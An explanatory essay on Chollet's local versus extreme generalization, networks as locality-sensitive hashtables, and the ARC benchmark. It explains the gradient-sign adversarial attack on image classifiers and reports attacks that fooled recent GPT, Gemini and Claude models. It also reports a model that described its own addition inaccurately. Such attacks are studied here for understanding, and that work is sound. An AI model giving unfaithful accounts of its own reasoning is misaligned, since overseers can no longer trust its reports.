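# Chollet on local and extreme generalization, and deep networks as locality-sensitive hashtables

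## What the 2017 essay claimed

François Chollet introduced the terms "local generalization" and "extreme generalization" in May 2017 in *The limitations of deep learning*, an essay on the Keras blog that he adapted from his textbook. Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a yearly competition in abstract puzzles for AI systems. Local generalization is the ability to handle new cases that resemble densely sampled training cases, and extreme generalization is the broader ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with past experience.

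The 2017 essay makes two claims that readers often conflate. The first is that deep networks work only near their training examples, because they transform one space smoothly into another. The second is a prediction that such networks would be unable to do certain tasks, including programming and scientific reasoning, however much data they had.

### How a network fits its examples

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To classify a photograph, a program turns it into a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives about 150,000 numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, for instance by replacing every negative sum with zero. The results go into a second layer with its own weights, and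 so on. A network with many layers is called "deep". The last layer produces a score for each possible label.

At the start the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training needs a loss, which is a single number that grows as the answers on the training examples get worse. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way,

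$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \nabla_w L,$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure depends on small changes in the weights making small changes in the output. A formula full of sudden jumps would give the gradient nothing to work with.

A network could reach a low loss on its training examples by storing them, so researchers hold some examples back and test the network on those. Generalization is performance on such new cases. The held-back examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, such as more pet photographs from similar cameras. Chollet asked how networks perform on cases that differ more from the training examples.

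### Paper balls, rockets and pedestrians

His argument treats any input, including text, as a point in space. An input encoded as 150,000 numbers is a point in a space of 150,000 dimensions. Most points in the space of pictures look like television static, and natural photographs are thought to occupy a much thinner, curved surface called a manifold. Chollet compared this manifold to a crumpled ball of paper, in which two spots may touch even though they are far apart on the sheet. The network flattens the sheet through a sequence of transformations, and each layer is like one movement of the hands.

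Chollet argued that a deep network needs two things to learn a task. Gradient descent must be able to find a continuous mapping from inputs to outputs, and the training examples must sample that mapping densely enough that every new input has near neighbours. In his view, most computer programs don't meet these conditions. Either no network of practical size can perform the task, or one exists but the transformation is too complex to learn, or the right data are missing. He wrote that more layers and more data would only "superficially palliate" the problem.

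These objections differ in strength. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had already reminded critics of a 1989 theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any function as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be a practical size or that training will find the right weights, so Chollet's worry still holds, but only about size and learning. His own example was sorting a fixed-length list of numbers, which he thought tremendously difficult for a network to learn even though the operation is continuous (changing one entry shifts the sorted list by no more than that change).

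Chollet illustrated local generalization with two examples. In the first, a deep network has to learn the launch parameters that land a rocket on the moon. It would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to cover the space of possible settings, whereas human engineers work out the physics and need only one or a few. In the second, a network controls a human body and has to learn to cross a city without getting hit by cars. The body would have to die many thousands of times before the network learned to behave safely, and the network would have to relearn most of this behaviour in a new city. People learn to avoid cars without dying because they can imagine what a car would do to them.

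The contrast is real, but the comparison overstates the humans' advantage. The engineers rely on physics that earlier generations built from many observations, and the pedestrian learned from parents. Chollet defines extreme generalization as requiring little or no *new* data, so a fair comparison would also have to count what each side already brings to the task. He addressed this in 2019.

### The panda and the gibbon

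Chollet's most vivid evidence was the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. The famous case comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. They took GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and a photograph that it labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Then they computed a gradient, as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. This shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. They kept only the direction of each change and gave all of them the same tiny size:

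$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the size of the change. In this case $\epsilon$ is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change doesn't affect the picture's 8-bit form, so saving the altered panda as a normal file would restore the original. The added pattern looks like noise on its own, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When the pattern was added to the panda, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

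Chollet describes the attack as adding a "gibbon" gradient to the panda image. The formula above only moves the image away from the label "panda", and the network happened to classify the result as "gibbon". Other attacks do aim at a chosen label.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to the inputs can have a large effect because they add up. If a layer sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction moves the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, that is about a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

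Chollet read the panda as evidence that networks are brittle and that their mapping differs deeply from human perception. The example fits the rest of his thesis less well, because the altered panda is closer to the original than any second photograph of a panda could be, and a system that classified images by pixel distance would have got it right. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a similar system, a network whose units each respond only to inputs near one particular point. On handwritten digits, their attack gave it an error rate of 55.4%, with low confidence in its mistakes, while a more conventional network reached 89.4% and stayed almost fully confident. One can still defend the thesis by arguing that the altered picture lies off the manifold of natural photographs, where training offered no guidance. But then "close to the training data" has to mean close *along the manifold*, which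 is much harder to measure.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that natural images contain patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive and a tiny change can reverse. To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network assigned it another class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly when the new classes were random, and 43.7% when the classes followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content always pointed to the wrong answer. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing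 would give 10%.

So the invisible patterns carry real information, and a network that uses them generalizes to new photographs. This somewhat weakens the charge that such networks are brittle, but it makes the gap between their perception and human perception look wider. However, Ilyas and colleagues noted that some adversarial examples exploit no such patterns, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the patterns are useful in any general sense.

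Adversarial images can also influence people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that the images sway viewers who see them only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same photograph with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Viewers chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, a much weaker effect than mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

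Stronger claims that humans and machines see alike have held up poorly. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often guess a machine's label even for pictures that look meaningless. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data. In the experiments with 48 possible labels, around 90% of participants matched the machine's labels more often than chance, but on average they did so on only about 10% of the pictures. When Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all shared some surface feature with the picture, agreement was only 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

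Deep networks are still vulnerable to adversarial examples, as Chollet's essay said they were. Training on such examples helps, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended image classifiers, published up to 2024, with undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary pictures and 75.28% under attack, while the best undefended model correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the defended models average 73.12% on ordinary pictures and 46.69% under attack. Large general-purpose models are vulnerable too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, misled recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models with barely visible changes in up to 97% of attempts.

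### The tasks out of reach

Chollet's list of tasks that deep learning could not do has held up much less well. He asked readers to imagine millions of product descriptions written by product managers, each paired with the source code that a team of engineers wrote to match. He wrote that even with this data, nobody could train a deep network to read a description and produce the codebase. He said the same of anything that requires reasoning, such as programming or applying the scientific method, and of long-term planning and algorithm-like data manipulation, all of which he considered out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them".

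AI models became capable at programming first. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their software skill as a length of time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, that length is about 12 hours, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists as a correction from 14.5.

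The exact number is unreliable. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author's median guess for the best model at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Still, half a working day would have been enough to prove the forecast wrong, and Opus 4.6 is already several versions old.

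*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a fairly direct test of whether AI models can apply the scientific method. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or expert designed each experiment, described it in words, read the results and chose the next one, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The coding agent's work is also relevant, because turning a plain description into working software is close to what Chollet had ruled out, although one experiment is smaller than a commercial product.

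Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, choosing ones with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Deciding what is worth studying may be harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for a human colleague. This gap in judgement is measured against researchers' preferences, since nobody ran the proposed studies to see which would pay off. It gives little reason to revive a claim of impossibility.

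Long-term planning is a vaguer target. TasteVal runs could last up to 120 hours, with a fixed budget to spread over a series of experiments, which requires planning over days. Neither TasteVal nor METR's measurements cover projects that last months or years.

Chollet's verdict on sorting was milder. He called it tremendously difficult. In a later edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, he made the argument about addition instead. He wrote that a network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums gets very good at them but never perfect, because it interpolates between examples and doesn't encode the carrying of digits. He put language models' accuracy at about 70% unless they can run code. Running code solves most of the practical problem, since a model that writes and runs a one-line sorting program will sort any list exactly, whether or not its weights contain anything like a sorting algorithm.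 Chollet could still be right about what the weights contain, which is his narrower point.

In a companion post, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet predicted systems that would combine geometric modules for intuition with algorithmic ones for reasoning and search, and draw on a shared library of reusable subroutines. He also expected these systems to be grown largely by search, with gradient descent used only within their parts. The design he predicted is a passable description of a language model that works through a problem in steps and calls other software, but such models aren't grown largely by search.

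In the later edition, Chollet maintains that networks that only apply what they stored in training still have the faults he listed in 2017. He says "everything changed" in 2024, when systems began to search or learn while working on a problem. This would preserve his 2017 theory and explain why his forecasts failed. But it's also possible that smooth mappings, given enough data, could always do more than he thought. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what a network stores and how it retrieves it, and the paper ball analogy is too loose to settle that.

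## How a locality-sensitive hashtable works, and how far a network resembles one

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet offered a more exact comparison than the paper ball. He wrote that deep networks are "conceptually similar" to a locality-sensitive hashtable, a memory that responds to a new query with what it has stored for similar ones.

### From exact lookup to lookup by similarity

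An ordinary hashtable stores pairs, such as names and phone numbers. A hash function turns each name into the number of a slot, and the program puts the phone number there. To find it again, the program applies the same function to the name and goes straight to the slot, so a lookup takes about as long with a hundred million names as with a hundred. A good hash function scatters similar names widely, which fills the slots evenly. But it also means that looking up a misspelt name finds nothing, so the table cannot generalize.

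A locality-sensitive hash function does the opposite and sends similar inputs to the same slot with high probability. *Algorithms for Similarity Search and Pseudorandomness* (2019) describes three early families of these functions, by Indyk and Motwani, by Broder and by Charikar. Charikar's is the easiest to picture. Treat every input as an arrow from the origin of a space, and cut the space in two with a random hyperplane through the origin, as a line cuts a plane. The hash function records which side the arrow is on:

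$$h_r(x) = \mathrm{sign}(\langle r, x\rangle).$$

Here $r$ is a random direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, $\langle r, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates of $r$ and $x$, and the result is one bit.

Two arrows get the same bit unless the hyperplane separates them. In the plane that contains both arrows, the hyperplane appears as a line through the origin at a random angle, and it separates the arrows only if it falls between them. If the angle between them is $\theta$, this happens with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the bits agree with probability $1-\theta/\pi$, as *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) proves.

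One bit gives only two slots, so programs use several independent hyperplanes and read the bits together as a slot number. *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)* (2017), which uses such tables to detect unusual data, gives the chance that all $K$ bits agree for two inputs separated by an angle $\theta$ as $(1-\theta/\pi)^K$. With eight bits, there are 256 slots, and two inputs 10 degrees apart share a slot about 63% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for two inputs at right angles.

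Missing a close neighbour 37% of the time is rather poor, and the usual remedy is to build several tables with different hyperplanes and look in all of them. With five tables the odds become much better:

| Angle between inputs | One bit agrees | All eight bits agree | Same slot in at least one of five tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 94% | 63% | 99% |
| 45° | 75% | 10% | 41% |
| 90° | 50% | 0.4% | 2% |

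### A table that beats any video game

A locality-sensitive hashtable learns in a limited sense, since each stored example lets it respond to new inputs nearby. This is local generalization. Chollet pointed out that the hash function alone determines how far the table generalizes from each example, regardless of the amount of data. More examples fill more slots, but each slot still covers the same range of inputs.

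Yet someone with unlimited training data could use the table to "solve" any video game, by sampling the possible situations densely and storing a good action for each. The table might then beat every human player, but nobody would learn anything about intelligence from it. Chollet made this argument in 2019, when AI companies were presenting victories at Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 as steps towards general intelligence. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

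In the 2019 version, Chollet accepted what his 2017 essay had denied, that deep networks could reach any level of skill at any task, given a dense enough sampling of its inputs and outputs. He now saw the obstacle as the amount of data needed, and cited a finding that 30 million training situations weren't enough for a network to learn to drive by imitation.

The number of combinations to cover grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the moon rocket has six launch settings, and ten values are enough to cover the range of each. That makes $10^6$, or a million, combinations to try. With ten settings, there are ten billion. At a million simulated launches a day, trying every combination takes a day for six settings and 27 years for ten. A photograph has about 150,000 numbers, and no amount of data could cover all their combinations.

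Chollet explains that networks can still classify photographs because real photographs lie on a manifold within the space of possible inputs. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, the training data therefore needs to cover only this manifold densely, especially near the boundaries between classes. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of ways in which real inputs vary. Nobody knows how many ways inputs vary in driving, let alone in language, so we can't use the argument to calculate in advance how much data is enough.

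### A hash function that learns

The analogy is weakest at the hash function. Random hyperplanes stay fixed however much data the table stores, but in a network, the layers before the output act as the hash function, and training changes them. The survey *Learning to Hash for Indexing Big Data* (2015) describes how engineers were already fitting hash functions to data. If the function improves with data, it may also generalize further.

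Dikkala, Kaplun and Panigrahy (2021), in *For Manifold Learning, Deep Neural Networks can be Locality Sensitive Hash Functions*, proved a version of this. In their model every class has its own manifold. Some hidden numbers determine which object a picture shows, for instance a particular dog, and others determine the pose, background and lighting. All classes vary in the same ways, so their manifolds have a common geometry. Let $r(x)$ be the network's internal representation of an input just before the output layer. It has the hash-like property if, for each manifold $M$ with average representation $\bar r_M$,

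$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x)-\bar r_M\|^2 \le \varepsilon,$$

while for inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ from two different manifolds

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x_1)-r(x_2)\|^2 \ge \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

with $\rho$ greater than 1. Two photographs of the same dog then land close together even if their pixels have little in common, which random hyperplanes in pixel space could never ensure.

The network in the proof has three layers. The first is very wide and has random weights that stay fixed. It produces so many nonlinear features that a weighted sum of them can approximate any sufficiently well-behaved function, including the one that recovers the object's identity from the picture. Training adjusts the other two layers and penalizes large weights. Using weight to represent pose or lighting doesn't help predict the label, so the best solution uses it to represent identity instead.

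With enough training classes, the property also holds for most classes that the network has never seen. The program can then learn a new class from one labelled example. It stores the example, and the network maps later pictures of the same object close to it. So how far this hash function generalizes depends on the data, contrary to what Chollet wrote about the hashtable.

But the new classes must come from the same family of manifolds as the old ones. A network trained on many dogs in many poses can learn a new dog from one picture, provided that the new dog varies in the same ways. The result doesn't cover new kinds of task. The proof for curved manifolds also adds a penalty on the spread within each class, which pushes the network towards the property being proved. In experiments, the effect was weaker on data that wasn't guaranteed to fit the theory. Dikkala and colleagues measured the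 ratio of the separation between classes to the spread within them. This ratio was between 11 and 29 for new classes of artificial data that fitted the theory, 3.36 for handwritten digits and 1.46 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

Chollet made the table's reach depend on the "abstraction capabilities of the hash function", which is consistent with this result, since a network that learns better abstractions has a longer reach. But the result is inconsistent with his word "fixed", and without that word the hashtable comparison doesn't imply a permanent ceiling on networks.

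### What counts as interpolation

Chollet also says that networks interpolate, meaning that they work out an answer for a new point from the known points around it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun objected to such descriptions in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They used the standard geometric definition, which counts a new point as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, or roughly the shape a tight wrapping around them would enclose.

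In high dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. Bárány and Füredi proved that, for points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only when there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, or roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images and in the internal representations of a trained image network. When they kept 10 of the network's 512 internal numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images in each of three collections lay inside the hull. With 30 numbers, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR-10. Networks do well on these images, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that networks extrapolate all the time and that the hull doesn't predict how well a model generalizes.

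They also argued that a low-dimensional manifold does not help, even if it is a single curve. For example, the hull of any set of points on a circle is a polygon inside the circle, so a new point on the circle always lies outside the hull, even with a million known points and a very close neighbour on either side.

The circle also shows that this barely weakens Chollet's claim. The new point lies between its neighbours *along the curve*, which is what he means by interpolation. *Deep Learning with Python* distinguishes interpolation on the manifold from averaging in the surrounding space, and notes that the pixel average of two handwritten digits usually isn't a digit. Ruis (2021) set out to reproduce the paper's main figure in a post titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, and concluded that people shouldn't use the hull definition when they talk about generalization.

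Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer to the few dimensions in which it mostly varies, and found that most test examples then lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Being inside the hull still wasn't a good guide to accuracy. Measures of closeness to the training data were better guides, as one would expect if the network worked like a hashtable.

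Balestriero and colleagues were right about the convex hull, but their result is compatible with local generalization. Chollet's version, however, depends on the manifold the network has learned, which nobody can inspect independently for a large model. If a model succeeds on a surprising input, a defender can always say that the input lay on the manifold. The claim is testable only if someone specifies beforehand which inputs are too far away.

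### From stored answers to stored programs

Language models made the original analogy seem too narrow, because a table of stored replies couldn't rewrite a poem that its user had just written. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet (2023) therefore changed what the table holds. He began with word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented words as points in a space. Its designers found that the step from "man" to "woman", when added to "king", led close to "queen". Adding this step works like a small program that turns male nouns into female ones, though nobody had trained the system to do so.

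In Chollet's account, a large language model contains millions of such programs, far more complex than a single step. A prompt is a query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite in the style of" point to a program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. The database is continuous, so a slightly different wording retrieves a slightly different program, and points between the stored programs yield new ones. Some of these work and others produce nonsense, which is how Chollet explains hallucinations. He presented this as one mental model among several, and in October 2024 he clarified that he had never meant a literal lookup table.

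Some failures fit the hashtable comparison well. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, for some months after its release ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. A trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the internet. In hashing terms, the two questions collided, and the model returned the answer it had stored for the common one.

Infinite Faculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains such mistakes differently. A model may memorize a famous riddle and fail on close variants, yet use a general method everywhere else. The post also argues that general methods should arise because gradient descent strengthens a method with every training example it works for, but strengthens a memorized fact only with that fact's own example, so the method tends to develop faster.

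Saying that a network stores programs rather than answers weakens the hashtable thesis more than Chollet acknowledges. A stored program works wherever it is correct, including on questions too far from the training examples for a stored answer to be useful. If a network could store the exact procedure for addition, a single lookup would cover sums that resemble nothing in the training data. Chollet denies that networks do this, as his remarks on carrying digits showed. Researchers can check his claim by examining the weights.

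### Addition inside two networks

Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave an early answer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorized these and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it answered almost all of the others correctly.

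By then the weights contained a general method. The network turned each number into an angle at a handful of frequencies and combined the angles with the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network then scored each candidate answer $c$ using $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the network, its performance collapsed.

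This is hard to reconcile with the idea that smooth transformations can't encode an exact procedure, but it isn't an example of extreme generalization. The network was trained on almost a third of all possible questions, which is a dense sampling, and it could only add on that one clock. It arranged the numbers on circles and moved smoothly around them, so its weights could be described both as "interpolating on the learned manifold" and as "running a general algorithm".

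Large models are messier. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum. Another worked out the last digit, using a component very like a table entry: it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which didn't match what the researchers had seen.

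The evidence partly supports both views. Parts of the computation are lookups, and the carrying procedure was absent, much as Chollet said. But the table entry covers every pair of numbers with those endings, and the same component was active in text that contained no explicit sum, for example where predicting the year of a journal volume required adding. The network combined small memorized facts into a procedure that handles many more cases than any one of them covers. This procedure may be less exact for much longer numbers, since a single pass through a fixed number of layers limits how much carrying the network can do.

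### Chained lookups

People also add long numbers in steps, using a small table many times. The table needs an entry for each pair of digits, with and without a carry, which makes $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ entries. Each lookup gives a digit to write down and a carry to take to the next column. A table that gave the sum of two ten-digit numbers in a single lookup would need $10^{20}$ entries. Although the small table doesn't generalize at all, the procedure that uses it can add numbers of any length, including ones nobody has added before.

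Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single fixed, finite lookup table can carry out any computation that any computer can, given an unlimited tape with the right instructions on it. At each step, his machine looks up its current state and the symbol in front of it, and the table entry specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A table that can carry out any computation in this way is called universal.

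A language model that reasons in steps has a similar structure. Each pass through the network produces a piece of text, which the model takes as input on the next pass. Even if each pass were only a hashtable lookup, a sequence of passes could do things that a single lookup can't.

Turing's result shows what a chain of lookups can do with the right table, but not whether training produces such a table. Real models also have a limited working text, and they make mistakes. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 unchecked steps is right only 37% of the time. Reliable steps, or a way to catch errors, therefore matter as much as the ability to take steps.

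*Deep Learning with Python* partly accepts the point. It describes a trained network on its own as a static database that can't recombine its contents for a new problem, a gap that the systems of 2024 began to fill. A system that reasons in steps is therefore not bound by the limits of a single lookup, but it still has to discover which lookups to chain when the task is new.

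## How Chollet turned the distinction into a measure and a test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. He first replaced the contrast between local and extreme generalization with four degrees.

A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game shows no generalization, because it never meets a position it hasn't already covered. An image classifier shows local generalization if it can label new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalization is the ability to handle unforeseen situations within one wide category of tasks. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. He thought that even the most advanced AI systems of 2019 fell short of this. His only examples of extreme generalization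 were humans and possibly some other intelligent species.

### How developers can buy skill

These degrees depend on what counts as new. A position may be new to a chess program, but the program's engineers know chess and may have written rules for positions of that kind. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before. This standard treats knowledge gained from training the same as knowledge from an engineer's hand-written rules.

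He set this standard because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either through priors, by building their own understanding of the task into the system, or through data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with general abilities that are useful elsewhere too. A chess computer can play equally well because its engineers built their understanding of chess into it, and it may be useless at everything else. The extreme case of relying on data is the hashtable that stores a good action for every situation in a video game. A high score on a known task is therefore no evidence of generalization unless we also know how much built-in knowledge and data went into it.

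### Intelligence as a formula

Chollet accordingly defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill at new tasks a system gains from given prior knowledge and experience. With some subscripts dropped, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

The average runs over all tasks $T$ in a chosen range. The value of a task is the product of $\omega_T$, a weight for how much the task matters, and $\theta_T$, the level of skill the system must reach. $C$ is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback that the system meets in training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system up to the required level, and $p_C$ is the probability of curriculum $C$.

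The fraction divides generalization difficulty, $GD$, by priors, $P$, plus experience, $E$. Chollet defined all three through algorithmic complexity. The complexity $H(s)$ of a string of symbols $s$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and $H(s\,|\,r)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when given $r$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough in the test, $R$ the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and $K_0$ the system before training. Then

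$$GD = \frac{H(S\,|\,R,K_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{H(S)-H(S\,|\,K_0)}{H(S)}.$$

$P$ is the share of the solution that the system contains from the start. $GD$ is the share still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the best training-time program. (Chollet's text describes it as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which is also what his argument requires.) Experience adds up the relevant information that each new piece of data $d_t$ gives to the system in its current state $K_t$:

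$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[H(S\,|\,K_t)-H(S\,|\,K_t,d_t)\big].$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts interact. Suppose two systems, a hashtable and another learner, reach the same skill at a small board game. The game has a value of 1, and each system has only one possible curriculum. The hashtable needs a million positions to reach that skill, and the other learner needs three.

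| Invented example | $GD$ | $P$ | $E$ | $GD/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtable, a million positions | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Fast learner, three positions | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The learner scores 50 times as high. The hashtable's experience is only 0.95, despite the million positions, because $E$ counts only information the system doesn't already have, and most of the positions repeat what earlier ones showed. Most of the gap comes from the difficulty term. A million positions cover the game so densely that any short program that handles them all will also handle the test, so the test required almost no generalization from the hashtable.

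Nobody can compute these numbers for a real system. To prove that a program is the shortest one with a certain output, you would have to rule out every shorter program, including some that keep running with no sign of whether they will stop. Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can approximate $H$ to within a fixed margin.

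Gurevich also objects that the ratios depend on the programming language. Switching languages can add a constant to every program length, which matters little for a single long program but can greatly change a ratio. If the two lengths in $GD$ are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both, it is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or almost 1. Fixing one language in advance would remove the ambiguity, but the lengths would still be uncomputable. Gurevich concludes that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on this mathematics, and that the mathematics serves better as inspiration. The formula does show which quantities a test has to control.

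### Coloured grids

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), controls them through its design. Each task has its own rule, which the test-taker must infer from usually about three demonstration pairs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid the rule produces. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must build the output with every cell correct. Chollet's original rules allowed three tries, and the later competitions allow two.

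The corpus has 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. The private tasks are meant to be new to developers as well as to their systems, as developer-aware generalization requires. To keep priors equal, Chollet limited the tasks to Core Knowledge, a set of concepts that developmental psychologists believe all people have from early childhood. It covers objects, goal-directed behaviour, counting and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry. No task requires language or facts about the world.

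In one of the simpler tasks, each input grid shows a red shape and a blue square on a black background. In the output, the blue square stays in place and the red shape has moved in a straight line until it touches the square. The shape, distance and direction change from one pair to the next, so copying an earlier output fails. A person sees one object move until it touches another, and can immediately apply that rule to a new grid. The task uses only Core Knowledge concepts, but the solver has to infer the rule from the three pairs.

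A system that only retrieves stored answers should score close to zero on the private tasks, however much other data it has stored, because the answers to other tasks follow other rules. A system that retrieves stored programs should succeed only on tasks for which it has stored the right program or a close variant. The first results fitted this prediction. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no deep-learning entry in the first public competition, in 2020, scored above 1%, and that OpenAI's original GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks.

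### The first version's flaws

In the 2019 paper, Chollet listed several weaknesses of ARC. It doesn't quantify how hard its tasks are to generalize to, and nobody had shown that a good score predicts ability at anything else. A thousand tasks might be too few and too similar, which would leave room for shortcuts. ARC scores every answer as either right or wrong, and its tasks might not capture Core Knowledge well.

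The shortcuts appeared within a year, when the winner of the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force search. The program had a library of hand-written operations on grids and tried combinations of them until one turned every demonstration input into its output. Chollet and colleagues later pooled all the entries and found that together they had solved 49% of the private tasks, in every case with some variation of this method. Part of the skill came from the priors that developers had written into the library, and the rest came from computing power. Chollet had himself suggested in 2019 that program search might solve ARC, but with a neural network guiding the search towards promising candidates.

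Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report other faults that came to light over four competitions. The competitions had all used the same 100 private tasks and had given entrants about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks. The hidden tasks also had no official human baseline, though two people who tried them to confirm that humans could solve them scored 97% and 98%. Ordinary people averaged lower scores in an independent study of 1,729 online workers, cited in the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, with 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

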